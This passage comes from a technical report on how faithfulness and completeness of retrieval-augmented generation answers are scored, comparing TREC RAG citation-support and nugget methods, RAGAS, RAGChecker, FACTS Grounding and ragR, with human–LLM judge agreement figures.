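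These kappas don't measure how well any two judges agree overall, because the researchers selected only pairs on which the first two judges disagreed. A new judge who matched one of them necessarily contradicted the other, and the easy pairs, on which everyone might have agreed, were left out. Suppose the independent person had also judged the 56% of from-scratch pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed, and had agreed with both every time. Overall agreement would then have been about 78% with GPT-4o and 70% with the assessor. The true figures would be lower, but a kappa near zero on the disputed pairs is compatible with fairly high agreement on the whole set.

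The result is evidence against treating the assessors' labels as the truth, but it is less clear how far it favours GPT-4o. The independent person gave "full support" to half of the disputed pairs, whereas the assessors had given "no support" to 47% of them. GPT-4o usually gave the higher label in a dispute, so a more lenient judge would agree with it more often, whether or not leniency was correct. A single person can't settle which standard is right, and Rashkin and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their own study, where the experts were stricter than the annotators.

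Llama's agreement with GPT-4o is even weaker evidence. Both models labelled about half of the disputed pairs "partial support". Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that different language models are likely to give similar labels, which makes a second model a poor check on the first.

### Typical errors

The team also read through some of the disputed pairs. GPT-4o made three kinds of error:

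- It confused related terms, such as "police" and "security specialists".
- It overlooked part of a sentence, especially the end, and so gave full support when a detail was missing from the passage.
- It gave partial support when the passage was on the same theme as the sentence but supported none of it.

The third error may explain some of the pairs that GPT-4o called partially supported and assessors called unsupported.

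Human assessors mostly made mistakes because they didn't read carefully. In particular, they missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. One assessor chose "no support" for a sentence stating that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated and that the relationship was age-appropriate, even though the passage gave both ages and called the romance "perfectly age-appropriate".

Human assessors also sometimes chose "full support" when the passage contained no evidence for the sentence. One sentence was about Swift dating Harry Styles soon after her breakup with Conor Kennedy. The passage was the introduction to an article about her relationships, and the published excerpt mentions Kennedy but not Styles. The assessor chose "full support", while GPT-4o correctly chose "no support". Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors in such cases relied on their own knowledge of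 the topic.

Some of the errors that the team attributes to GPT-4o are debatable. One sentence said that "some partners" had reportedly taken advantage of Swift's naivety. GPT-4o chose partial support, which the team marked as a mistake because it considered the sentence fully supported. But the excerpt from the passage mentions only one partner, John Mayer, so a strict reader could defend GPT-4o's label. Another sentence called one of Swift's relationships controversial, and the passage described the relationship as possibly illegal in many states because she was 20 and her boyfriend was 17. GPT-4o again chose partial support, and the team again thought the label was too low. The three label definitions don't specify how much a judge may infer, so it is unclear whether "possibly illegal" fully supports "controversial".

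### Why rankings agree when labels don't

GPT-4o and the assessors often chose different labels, but their labels ranked the 45 submissions in a similar order. Thakur and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau in three ways. The first treats each submission's score on each topic as a separate item. The second ranks the submissions within each topic and averages the resulting taus. The third averages each submission's scores over all topics before ranking.

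| Level | From scratch: precision | From scratch: recall | Label shown: precision | Label shown: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 0.470 | 0.539 | 0.611 | 0.671 |
| Within topics, averaged | 0.596 | 0.644 | 0.629 | 0.695 |
| Whole submissions | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.792 | 0.822 |

Forty-five submissions make 990 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.884 means the two judges ordered about 933 of those pairs the same way and 57 the opposite way.

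Averaging explains much of the difference between the levels, as it did for AutoAIS. In the from-scratch condition, each submission had about 150 labels overall but only a handful per topic, so errors were less likely to cancel out within a topic. GPT-4o's leniency had little effect on the ranking because it raised the scores of nearly every submission.

The wide range of quality also made it easier for GPT-4o to match the assessors' ranking. The assessors' precision scores ran from about 0.1 to 0.79, and almost any sensible judge can separate systems that far apart, but close competitors are harder to rank. A submission from the group TREMA-UNH came fourth in the assessors' ranking with 0.709, yet GPT-4o placed it above two submissions that the assessors had scored at 0.717 and 0.777. A research group choosing between its two best versions would care more about reversals like these than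 about the overall tau.

One submission, webis-manual, accounts for about 25 of the 57 reversed pairs. It scored roughly 0.1 with the assessors and 0.70 with GPT-4o. In the published results, its average answer length is under two sentences for the human scores and about 14 for GPT-4o's. The two scores may therefore cover different amounts of text, in which case these reversals are not disagreements about support.

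When assessors saw the machine's label, agreement on single labels rose but agreement on the ranking fell, from 0.884 to 0.792 for precision. A likely reason for the fall is the smaller number of topics, which left about 93 labels per submission and made the averages noisier. GPT-4o's judgements were good enough to sort the 2024 submissions into broadly better and worse ones, but not to determine whether a particular citation could be trusted.

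### The 2025 track

Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe the second edition. It kept the labels, the two scores, the rule for uncited sentences and the restriction to the first citation. The main changes affecting support evaluation were:

- **Longer questions.** Short search queries gave way to "narratives" of two or three sentences, which the organisers generated automatically from groups of related queries. One asks about the social impact of sport, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and also about how equipment, training and mindset affect athletes and the popularity of different sports.
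- **A new machine judge.** GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, replaced GPT-4o.
- **No post-editing.** The organisers compared separate human and machine assessments, so the anchoring problem did not arise.

Human support scores are available for 17 narratives. The table covers the 55 submissions that both judges scored. The medians and taus were calculated for this report from the published scores.

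| | NIST assessors | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest weighted precision | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Median weighted precision | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Lowest weighted precision | Under 0.04 | 0.09 |

Tau between the two rankings of whole submissions is about 0.82 for precision and 0.84 for recall. Upadhyay and colleagues found more scatter for individual narratives, but concluded that GPT-OSS 120B is a reliable substitute for human assessment when scoring whole submissions. These taus are lower than the 2024 from-scratch figures, but the questions, systems and number of topics all changed, so the difference doesn't show that GPT-OSS 120B is a worse judge than GPT-4o.

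"Reliable substitute" fairly describes the overall ranking of systems but not their scores. The machine was again more lenient than the assessors, by an amount that varied a good deal between systems. Assessors gave nearly equal precision scores to rag25_qwen3_20_ag (0.511) and lg_nt_q4d12l3_c (0.495), while GPT-OSS 120B gave them 0.568 and 0.804. Anyone who saw only the machine's scores would conclude that the second system was far better, and subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct this.

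An evaluator could correct for uneven leniency by having people label a small random sample of each system's output, estimating how far the machine overrates each system, and adjusting the scores. This would take much less human time than judging everything, but the sample would have to be large enough to detect differences between systems that perform similarly.

As of early December 2026, the organisers had not published support results from a 2026 edition. A related project, TREC Auto-Judge, tests automatic judges. Researchers submit a judge, and the project runs it on submissions to four of the 2025 tracks. The project evaluates the judge with several measures, including Kendall's tau between the judge's ranking and each track's official ranking. Its proposal, *TREC Auto Judge*, lists RAG among the 2026 tracks that could take part.

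Support scores also don't measure whether an answer is useful. In 2025, a passage about college sport was judged to fully support a sentence saying that sport's impact is "multi-faceted" and includes pay, inclusion, culture and business. The sentence mostly repeats the user's question, and a general statement like this is easier to support than a specific one. The submission with the highest human support score, no-llm-refined, had the lowest completeness score (0.06) of the 20 submissions that assessors checked by hand for essential facts, called vital nuggets.

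## TREC nuggets: scoring whether an answer is complete

An answer can be faithful and still leave out most of what the reader asked for. In the footbridge example, an answer that gave only the opening date would score 1/1 for faithfulness and 1/3 for completeness. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran et al., 2026) describes a system that failed this way. It drafted a 922-word report on compliance rules for AI in hiring, and a review step then prompted the model to add a citation to the opening sentence. The model returned only that sentence, 21 words long, and the system submitted it as the whole report. A faithfulness score can't detect this, because one well-cited sentence can get full marks. The report scored 0 for completeness, while two of the team's other systems scored 1 on the same question.

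To score completeness, an evaluator needs a list of what a good answer should contain. TREC calls each item a nugget, a term from its 2003 question-answering track. A nugget is a fact specific enough for an assessor to decide whether an answer contains it. TREC's nuggets come from all the relevant passages that the assessors or models have found, while EnterpriseRAG-Bench takes each of its similar lists from a single gold answer.

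### From passages to a score

Upadhyay and colleagues describe the procedure for the 2025 track:

1. **Judge passages for relevance.** Language models split each narrative into about ten parts at most, called sub-narratives, and people check the result. The narrative about sport has nine, including "athlete compensation issues" and "business influences in sports". Assessors then grade passages from 0 to 4. A passage gets 1 if it is only generally related, 2 if it addresses one sub-narrative, 3 for two or three, and 4 for four or more.
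2. **Extract nuggets.** Several language models read every passage graded 1 or higher and propose nuggets, and GPT-4.1 merges their lists. Assessors can then rewrite unclear nuggets and split complicated ones.
3. **Label each nugget vital or okay.** A good answer must contain the vital nuggets. The okay ones are useful but not essential.
4. **Map nuggets to sub-narratives.** If a nugget fits none of them, the assessor or model creates a new one.
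5. **Match nuggets to the answer.** For each nugget, a judge decides whether the answer supports it fully, partly or not at all.

The labels in the last step have the same names as the track's citation labels, but here the judge looks for the nugget in the answer and ignores the citations. A system therefore gets credit for a fact it recalled from training. TREC's stricter RAGTIME track counts a nugget only if the answer states it correctly and grounds it in citations, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026).

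The RAG Track calculates two scores for each answer:

strict vital recall = vital nuggets that the answer fully supports / all vital nuggets

sub-narrative coverage = sub-narratives with at least one fully supported nugget / all sub-narratives

Here is the track's example for the sport narrative:

| Nugget | Label | Sub-narrative | Support in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete compensation is highly unequal and controversial | Vital | Athlete compensation issues | Full |
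| International events such as the Olympics and World Cup foster national pride | Vital | Sports and cultural influence | Partial |
| Business interests shape athlete pay, media rights, and management structures | Vital | Business influences in sports | Partial |
| Sports foster social cohesion and community identity | Okay | Societal impact of sports | Full |
| Major leagues profit most from broadcast deals, sponsorships, and merchandising | Okay | Business influences in sports | None |

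The answer fully supports one of the three vital nuggets and partially supports the other two. Strict vital recall gives no credit for partial support, so the score is 1/3. If partial support received half credit, as it does in the track's citation scores, the score would be (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 2/3.

The answer covers two of the four sub-narratives in the table, athlete compensation and the societal impact of sport, but not culture or business. The example has no nuggets for the other five sub-narratives. The nugget about social cohesion raises sub-narrative coverage but doesn't affect strict vital recall, because it is labeled "okay" rather than "vital".

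Strict vital recall also depends on how finely the assessors divide the facts. Suppose the answer mentions athlete pay and media rights but not management structures. If the sentence about business interests is a single nugget, the answer gets no credit for it. If an assessor had split that sentence into three vital nuggets, the same answer would support two of them, and its recall would rise from 1/3 to 3/5.

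Kun-Third had the highest strict vital recall (0.39) of the 20 submissions whose answers assessors matched by hand. It usually addressed each part of the question (sub-narrative coverage was 0.70) but omitted many of the specific facts. Its citations, which completeness scores don't measure, were worse than average, with a weighted precision of 0.36 compared with a median of 0.44 for the submissions with human support scores.

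### What happens when models do the work

The 2025 organisers scored the submissions in four ways. The first relied most on assessors, but language models still drafted the nuggets.

| Relevance grades | Nuggets | Matching | Kun-Third | Average of 20 submissions | Tau with first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Models, edited by assessors | Assessors | 0.39 | 0.25 | |
| Assessors | Models, edited by assessors | GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
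| Assessors | Models | GPT-4.1 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Models | Models | GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.82 |

The scores are for strict vital recall on 22 narratives. The averages and taus are calculated from the published scores, which the organisers rounded to two decimal places.

Replacing the assessors with GPT-4.1 in the matching step raised the scores of all 20 submissions, although the nuggets and answers were the same. Kun-Third's fully automatic score, 0.43, is the closest to its human score because GPT-4.1's more lenient matching was partly offset by the nuggets from automatically graded passages, which happened to be harder to satisfy. The close match therefore doesn't show that full automation is the most accurate method.

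The three tau values are too close to rank the methods by. Twenty submissions make 190 pairs, and the automatic methods reversed 14, 19 and 15 of them respectively. Upadhyay and colleagues also compared scores on individual narratives, where the differences were clearer. Strict vital recall agreed best with the assessors when only the matching was automatic, and worst when every step was automatic. Sub-narrative coverage was less sensitive to who wrote the nuggets, but automatic matching still changed the order of the submissions.

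*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 45 submissions to the 2024 track on 56 topics. For 36 topics, assessors edited nuggets that GPT-4o had drafted, which took about an hour per topic. For the other 20, they wrote the nuggets from scratch, which took about two and a half hours per topic. At that rate, writing nuggets from scratch for all 301 topics would have taken about 750 hours, not including the time needed to match them to answers.

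On the 36 topics with edited nuggets, fully automatic scoring ranked whole submissions much as the assessors did, with a tau of 0.887. Within single topics, the average tau was only 0.490. When GPT-4o matched answers against the assessors' edited nuggets, the average rose to 0.662. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that full automation is adequate for comparing systems but not for working out why a particular answer failed.

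Agreement was lower on the topics where assessors had written the nuggets themselves, with a tau of 0.727 for whole submissions. Part of the drop from 0.887 is due to the smaller number of topics, since tau was 0.826 on a 20-topic subset with edited nuggets. The rest may be because edited nuggets still resemble GPT-4o's drafts. If so, the 0.887 partly reflects how closely GPT-4o's judgments match its own drafts.

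A model and an assessor can produce quite different nugget lists for the same question. For a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, the automatic nuggets included that rulers waged wars to capture more slaves and that they exchanged slaves for firearms. The edited list had separate "okay" nuggets for the sale of war captives, criminals and debtors. The sample answer mentioned none of these groups, so it missed three nuggets for what might have been a single nugget in another list.

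GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors in 2024, whereas GPT-4.1 was more lenient than them in 2025. GPT-4o marked 27% of the edited nuggets as fully supported, compared with 36% for the assessors. Much of the difference was in partial support, which scores zero and which GPT-4o assigned almost three times as often as the assessors did. The models, questions and answers all changed between the two years, so it isn't clear why the direction reversed. Applying a correction based on GPT-4o's strictness in 2024 would have made the 2025 scores less accurate.

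Neither study tested automatic nuggets with human matching, which would be needed to separate the two steps completely. The 2026 track comes closer because, in its second batch of 25 narratives, GPT-6.1 Sol matched the same answers to two nugget lists, one written by assessors and one generated automatically. Two teams have published their official results. Zendel and colleagues give figures for the whole track and for brief-hybrid, one of their systems. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for DMLabRAGMerge.

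| Strict vital recall | Assessors' nuggets | Automatic nuggets |
|---|---|---|
| brief-hybrid | 0.691 | 0.644 |
| Track median | 0.488 | 0.155 |
| DMLabRAGMerge | 0.461 | 0.077 |

Replacing the assessors' nuggets with the automatic ones barely affected brief-hybrid's score but cut DMLabRAGMerge's to a sixth. Anyone relying on the automatic list would conclude that DMLabRAGMerge's answers contained almost nothing essential, although they scored only slightly below the median on the assessors' list.

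Zendel and colleagues found that longer answers tended to score higher, especially with automatic nuggets, where the average correlation between length and score was 0.72. Some correlation is expected, since nugget recall doesn't penalize padding. But length doesn't explain the results in the table, because DMLabRAGMerge's answers averaged 996 words and brief-hybrid's averaged 834.

On this evidence, nugget creation is the most damaging step to automate. Automating it lowered agreement within topics in 2024 and changed the scores drastically in 2026. Automatic matching mainly shifts scores up or down, although it also reorders some submissions. If assessors have time for only one step, they should write or edit the nuggets, because they can do this once per question and reuse the nuggets for every answer.

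*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that systems can reach near-perfect automatic scores when the grader's materials are known, which is a reason to keep those materials private. NIST's *2025 RAG Search Track* (2025) page now offers the sub-narratives for download, with a warning not to use them as test data.

### Comparing two answers side by side

Nugget scoring requires someone to decide what a good answer contains. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) avoided this by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which was better.

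For each of the 301 topics from the 2024 RAG Track, hired writers and GPT-4o both wrote a bulleted list, an essay and a news-style article from the same 20 passages. The researchers then recruited 420 crowd workers to compare the answers for 65 of the topics. Five workers judged each of 1,352 pairs on seven questions, making 47,320 judgements. The questions included which answer "looks at more aspects of the topic", which explained things in more detail and which was better overall.

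A single judgement cost about $0.06, so a verdict based on five votes cost $0.30. The judging cost $3,673 in total, including pilot studies and fees.

The workers often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the seven questions, was 0.19. It rose to 0.41 when the researchers removed roughly the least reliable quarter of workers, and to 0.48 when they also removed the fifth of pairs that had no clear majority on most questions. Part of this increase comes from how the researchers chose what to remove. The method for estimating reliability gives low scores to workers who often disagree with the others, and pairs without a majority are by definition ones that workers disagreed about. Some of those pairs may have contained items too similar for anyone to tell apart. Three of the researchers judged 30 of the pairs and agreed little better than chance, with an alpha of 0.03.

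Workers agreed more when they compared two answers than when they rated answers one at a time. In a smaller test, workers rated 47 answers on a four-point scale, and alpha was only 0.21 after the correction for unreliable workers. With the same correction, alpha for comparisons was 0.41. Workers also agreed more about coverage than about most other qualities. With both corrections, alpha was 0.51 for breadth and for depth, which suggests that people can recognise the more complete of two answers without a list of nuggets.

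Gienapp and colleagues used the human rankings to test a cheaper method, which scores an answer by its similarity to a reference answer. For each topic, they took the answer people had ranked highest as the reference and ordered the other five by similarity to it. They tried BERTScore and two measures of shared wording, BLEU and ROUGE-L. The correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.09 to 0.34, depending on the measure and the question. For breadth of coverage, the highest correlation was only 0.25. Even when the measures only had to order the best and worst of the five correctly, no correlation was above 0.48.

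They advise against scoring by similarity to a reference answer. Using several references per topic might work better than the single one tested, but a good answer could still choose different facts or words, and a bad answer could still copy a reference's phrasing while omitting an essential point.

Comparing all 990 pairs of the 2024 track's submissions side by side on one topic would cost about $297 at Gienapp's rate. Evaluators can judge only a sample of the pairs, but every new system needs new human judgements, whereas a nugget list can be reused. A comparison also doesn't identify the facts missing from the losing answer.

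People may also prefer the less complete answer. The 2026 track used side-by-side comparisons as well as nuggets, and Zendel and colleagues entered two systems in both. In the first batch, sol-research-first had the higher strict vital recall, 0.892 against 0.853, measured with nugget lists that assessors had written. But owa-glm5 did better in the human comparisons on 13 of the 17 narratives. On a question about school safety, owa-glm5's answer contained a quarter of the vital items and won 13 of its 14 comparisons, while sol-research-first's answer contained three quarters and won 6 of 14.

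The answers from owa-glm5 were shorter and easier to read, with sentences averaging 22 words instead of 35. That may be why assessors preferred them, but the preference was no stronger on narratives where the difference in readability was larger. In the second batch, assessors wrote nuggets from the documents before comparing any answers, and sol-research-first came out ahead. Writing the nuggets may have made the assessors pay more attention to missing facts. However, the narratives were also different, and the second result could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

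## RAGAS: splitting an answer into claims and counting the supported ones

RAGAS (Retrieval Augmented Generation Assessment) takes the question, the retrieved passages and the answer as inputs, and a language model does all the judging. It doesn't need a list of essential facts for every question, as nugget scoring does, or paid assessors like those who judged citations at TREC. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for developers who have no reference answers and want to compare many versions of a system quickly.

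### Two prompts and a division

RAGAS scores faithfulness by the usual three-step procedure, with one prompt for each of the first two steps:

1. **Split.** The model receives the question and the answer, and must "create one or more statements from each sentence in the given answer". The aim is to turn long sentences into short, focused assertions.
2. **Check.** The model receives the retrieved passages and the list of statements. For each statement, it writes a brief explanation and then a yes or no on whether the passages support it.
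3. **Divide.** The score is the share of statements that got a yes.

RAGAS has no label for partial support, because splitting a sentence into claims should separate the supported part from the rest. It scores an answer by the share of its claims that are supported, whereas AutoAIS, the entailment-based method, gave each answer a single verdict.

RAGAS also scores answer relevance. The model writes several questions that the answer would fit, and the score is their average similarity to the user's question.

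Es and colleagues tested RAGAS on 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, which ChatGPT had not seen in training. ChatGPT wrote a question about each page and answered it twice, once with the page's introduction and once without. Two annotators chose the more faithful answer in each pair and agreed in about 95% of cases. In 95% of pairs, RAGAS gave the higher faithfulness score to the answer they chose. ChatGPT's own faithfulness ratings from 0 to 10 matched the annotators in 72% of pairs. When asked to pick the better answer, ChatGPT matched them in 54%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

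That test is now dated. It used GPT-3.5, and the pairs were easy to judge because one answer in each came from a model that had no access to the facts. A developer choosing between two retrievers has to detect much smaller differences.

RAGAS is still widely used. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) used version 0.4 to compare 167 combinations of RAG components, with GPT-5.1 both writing and judging the answers. When Claude Opus 4.7 scored 220 examples with the same instructions, its agreement with GPT-5.1 was low (kappa = 0.35). In a separate check with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the second judge, the absolute scores changed but the ranking of the four main configurations did not. The paper therefore treats the exact scores as approximate and bases its conclusions on the ranking.

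Other tools use "faithfulness" for a different formula. DeepEval counts the claims that the passages do not contradict, so a claim the passages never mention still counts as faithful. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports DeepEval scores of 0.893 to 0.902 for systems with retrieved passages, and 0.978 for a model with no passages, because there was no text to contradict its claims. Under the RAGAS formula, the model without passages should score close to 0.

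### How splitting changes the score

Suppose a system writes, "The library closed on 14 March 2019 because its roof was leaking." The retrieved passage gives the closing date but not the reason. The score depends on how the splitter divides this sentence into claims.

| Statements | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| The library closed on 14 March 2019. / It closed because its roof was leaking. | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
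| It closed in 2019. / It closed in March. / It closed on the 14th of the month. / It closed because its roof was leaking. | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |

The answer and the passage are the same in every row, and even a perfect judge would produce all three scores. A splitter that also divided the reason into smaller claims would lower the score again. A developer who changes the splitter, or the model that does the splitting, can therefore see the faithfulness score rise even though the system being evaluated hasn't changed.

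Using one splitter for every system removes part of the problem, but a system that surrounds each doubtful claim with easily supported detail will still score higher than one that makes the same claim without that detail. Published scores may also not be comparable, because researchers adapt the method. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), for example, replaces the RAGAS claim splitter with its own.

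A researcher could measure how much splitters disagree by giving several of them the same answers and having one judge check all the resulting statements. Es and colleagues used a single splitter throughout, so their validation can't show how much splitters disagree. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence by varying the unit that a judge works on. It used about 400 long responses that people had labeled for whether a document supported everything in them. The judge gave a verdict on the whole response under one prompt and labeled each sentence separately under another.

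| Judge | Unsupported responses missed: judged whole | Judged by sentence | Supported responses rejected: judged whole | Judged by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 34% | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95% | 56% | 4% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 32% | 1% | 17% |

The models missed most of the responses containing an unsupported claim when they judged each response as a whole. They caught far more when they judged sentence by sentence, though Claude and GPT-4o also rejected many more good responses. Part of the difference comes from the sentence-level prompt's instruction to be very strict. With another sentence-level prompt that lacked this instruction, the three models missed 47%, 69% and 53% of the unsupported responses, respectively. Smaller units therefore help a judge detect errors, but results from two prompts that use the same unit can still differ by 10 to 20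 percentage points.

### RAGChecker: adding a reference answer

RAGChecker, built by Ru and colleagues, also measures completeness and correctness by adding a reference answer to each question. A language model splits the reference and the system's answer into claims. It then checks the answer's claims against the reference and the passages, and the reference's claims against the answer and the passages.

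| Measure | Claims counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Answer claims that the reference supports | All answer claims |
| Recall (completeness) | Reference claims that the answer supports | All reference claims |
| Claim recall (evidence coverage) | Reference claims that the passages support | All reference claims |
| Context utilization | Reference claims that both the passages and the answer support | Reference claims that the passages support |
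| Faithfulness | Answer claims that the passages support | All answer claims |
| Noise sensitivity | Answer claims that the passages support but the reference does not | All answer claims |
| Hallucination | Answer claims that neither supports | All answer claims |
| Self-knowledge | Answer claims that the reference supports but the passages do not | All answer claims |

The overall score is F1, which combines precision and recall.

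The retriever missed a reference claim if it is absent from the passages, and the generator left it out if it is in the passages but not in the answer. In Ru and colleagues' results for GPT-4 with a keyword retriever, the passages contained 74.0% of the reference claims, and context utilization, the share of those claims that appeared in the answer, was 61.4%. Out of 100 reference claims, the retriever missed 26 and the generator left out about 29 of the 74 it received. With the better neural retriever, the retriever missed about 17 and the generator left out about 33. These counts are approximate because they multiply averages, but they suggest that the generator lost more claims than the retriever did.

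The wrong claims can be sorted in the same way. With the keyword retriever, 87.9% of GPT-4's claims were faithful, but the reference supported only 61.0%. The remaining 39.0% consisted of hallucinations (8.7 points) and claims taken from the passages (30.3 points). Most of the claims taken from the passages (26.2 points) came from passages that also contained a reference claim, so filtering out irrelevant passages would have removed few of them.

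A claim counts as "wrong" here whenever the reference does not support it. A true and useful detail from a passage counts as noise if the reference omits it, so some of the 30.3 points may come from harmless details. For six of the ten subject areas, GPT-4 produced the references by expanding short human answers into long ones.

A change that improves some measures can also worsen others. Ru and colleagues added instructions to the generator's prompt to stay faithful, use more of the relevant evidence and ignore noise. Faithfulness rose from 92.2% to 93.6% and context utilization from 59.2% to 63.7%, but noise sensitivity worsened from 35.4% to 38.1%.

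The RAGChecker team compared its automatic scores with human judgement on 280 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same question. Two annotators rated how strongly they preferred one answer to the other on correctness, completeness and overall quality. The table gives the Pearson correlation between these preferences and the differences in the answers' automatic scores.

| | Correctness | Completeness | Overall |
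|---|---|---|---|
| RAGChecker | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Best RAGAS measure | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| One annotator with the other | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

RAGChecker's scores agreed most closely with the annotators' judgments, though RAGAS had a slightly higher rank correlation for completeness (0.61 against 0.58). The RAGAS score in this comparison measures the answer's similarity to the reference, not its faithfulness. The annotators also didn't compare how well the passages supported the answers, so these correlations are evidence for RAGChecker's precision, recall and F1 but not for its faithfulness score.

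### A faithful answer can be useless

Suppose someone asks why the library closed, and the system answers with a sentence copied from a passage, "The library has two floors." The passage supports the answer's only statement, so faithfulness is 1. A system tuned only for faithfulness could learn to copy or to say very little.

RAGChecker catches this because neither the answer nor the reference supports any of the other's claims. RAGAS has no reference, so it has to rely on answer relevance. Given this answer, a model would probably generate a question about how many floors the library has, while the original question was why it closed. But both questions are about the library, so their similarity won't be close to zero. In Es and colleagues' test, answer relevance matched the annotators in 78% of pairs, compared with 95% for faithfulness.

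A system can also give faithful but unhelpful answers when retrieval fails. In *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering*, Ros, Pov and colleagues (2026) tested five generators on 200 questions about telecommunications documents. Their best retriever put the correct passage among the top three for only 28.5% of the questions. Qwen3.5-9B still had the highest faithfulness score of the five generators, 0.859, but its factual correctness, an F1 score against a reference answer, was 0.303. The retriever did find a passage from the correct file for 70% of the questions, so the generator may sometimes have had part of the answer.

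### FACTS Grounding: disqualifying evasive responses

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, deals with the loophole by disqualifying responses that don't address the request. It has 1,719 examples, half of them kept private to make it harder to train models on the test data. Each example contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a question or a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. The benchmark has no retriever, so its scores measure only how well a model keeps to the text it receives.

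The first version, which Jacovi and colleagues published in January 2025, used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. The scoring worked as follows:

1. Each judge decides whether the response sufficiently addresses the request. The benchmark disqualifies the response if all three agree that it does not.
2. Each judge decides whether the document supports every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim fails the whole response.
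3. Each judge's score is the share of responses that pass, with disqualified responses counted as failures. The final score is the average over the judges.

In one of the team's examples of a disqualified response, the user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The response says only that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue, which is supported but gives no reason.

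Disqualification lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The rule requires unanimity, so it removes only the worst responses. On 450 responses that humans had labelled for whether they addressed the request, the judges were right only 67% to 70% of the time. Their error rates imply that two thirds of the responses had the same label, so always choosing that label would have been right 67% of the time. The check should catch a copied irrelevant sentence, but it is unlikely to penalise an answer that covers half of what the user asked.

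Using several judges reduces self-preference bias. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models.

The second version appeared in December 2025. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the examples but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the prompt. These are some of the scores they published:

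| Model | FACTS Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Stronger models have come out since then.

These percentages are shares of responses in which every claim is supported, so they can't be compared with RAGAS scores, which are shares of supported claims. If each claim in a 20-claim response independently had a 98% chance of being supported, the whole response would pass only 67% of the time (0.98 to the power of 20). A model that writes longer responses has more chances to fail, which may partly explain why newer models sometimes score lower than older ones, as GPT-5.1 does, although Cheng and colleagues do not test this.

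The new judges match human ratings better than the old ones did but still make many mistakes. On 320 human-rated responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught about half of those that contained an unsupported claim and wrongly rejected 17% of the good ones. GPT-5 caught about two thirds and wrongly rejected 27%. People accepted 79% of the responses, while the two judges accepted 77% and 64%, or about 70% on average. A gap of a few points between two models on the leaderboard could therefore come from the judges' errors. Both judges also come from companies whose models are on the leaderboard, and the second version has no judge from Anthropic.

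### ragR: giving people the same task as the software

In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) had people check individual statements to test their own version of RAGAS, written for the programming language R. Neither the FACTS tests nor the original RAGAS validation included such a check. They wrote 30 questions about each of three documents: an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media in education, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. For each question, the system retrieved five passages. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, split them into statements and judged them.

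Two annotators then judged the same items under a written protocol:

| Measure | Item | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Context precision | Each retrieved passage | It is useful if it meaningfully helps to answer the question, even in part. |
| Context recall | Each statement in the reference answer | The passages must state it or clearly and directly imply it. One important unsupported claim fails the whole statement. |
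| Faithfulness | Each statement in the system's answer | The passages must support it. Paraphrase is fine, and general truth is irrelevant. |
| Answer relevance | The whole answer | 1 if it directly answers the question, 0.5 if it does so only partly or indirectly, 0 if it fails to. |

The annotators could not use outside knowledge, web searches or AI tools. They worked separately, without seeing each other's labels or the software's. In ambiguous cases, they had to rely on the most literal evidence, and they could record their reasons in a notes field.

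The ranges below cover the three documents.

| Measure | Items | Annotators agreed with each other | Software agreed with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context precision | 450 | 95–97% | 81–88% |
| Context recall | 130 | 97–98% | 82–99% |
| Faithfulness | 383 | 95–96% | 90–93% |
| Answer relevance | 90 | 97–100% | 80–90% |

Rehman and colleagues describe the software's agreement with the annotators as strong to very strong. That description is too generous for faithfulness. The annotators marked nearly every statement as supported, so a judge could agree with them most of the time without finding any errors. The last column of the next table gives the agreement, implied by the published figures, that a judge would reach by always answering "supported".

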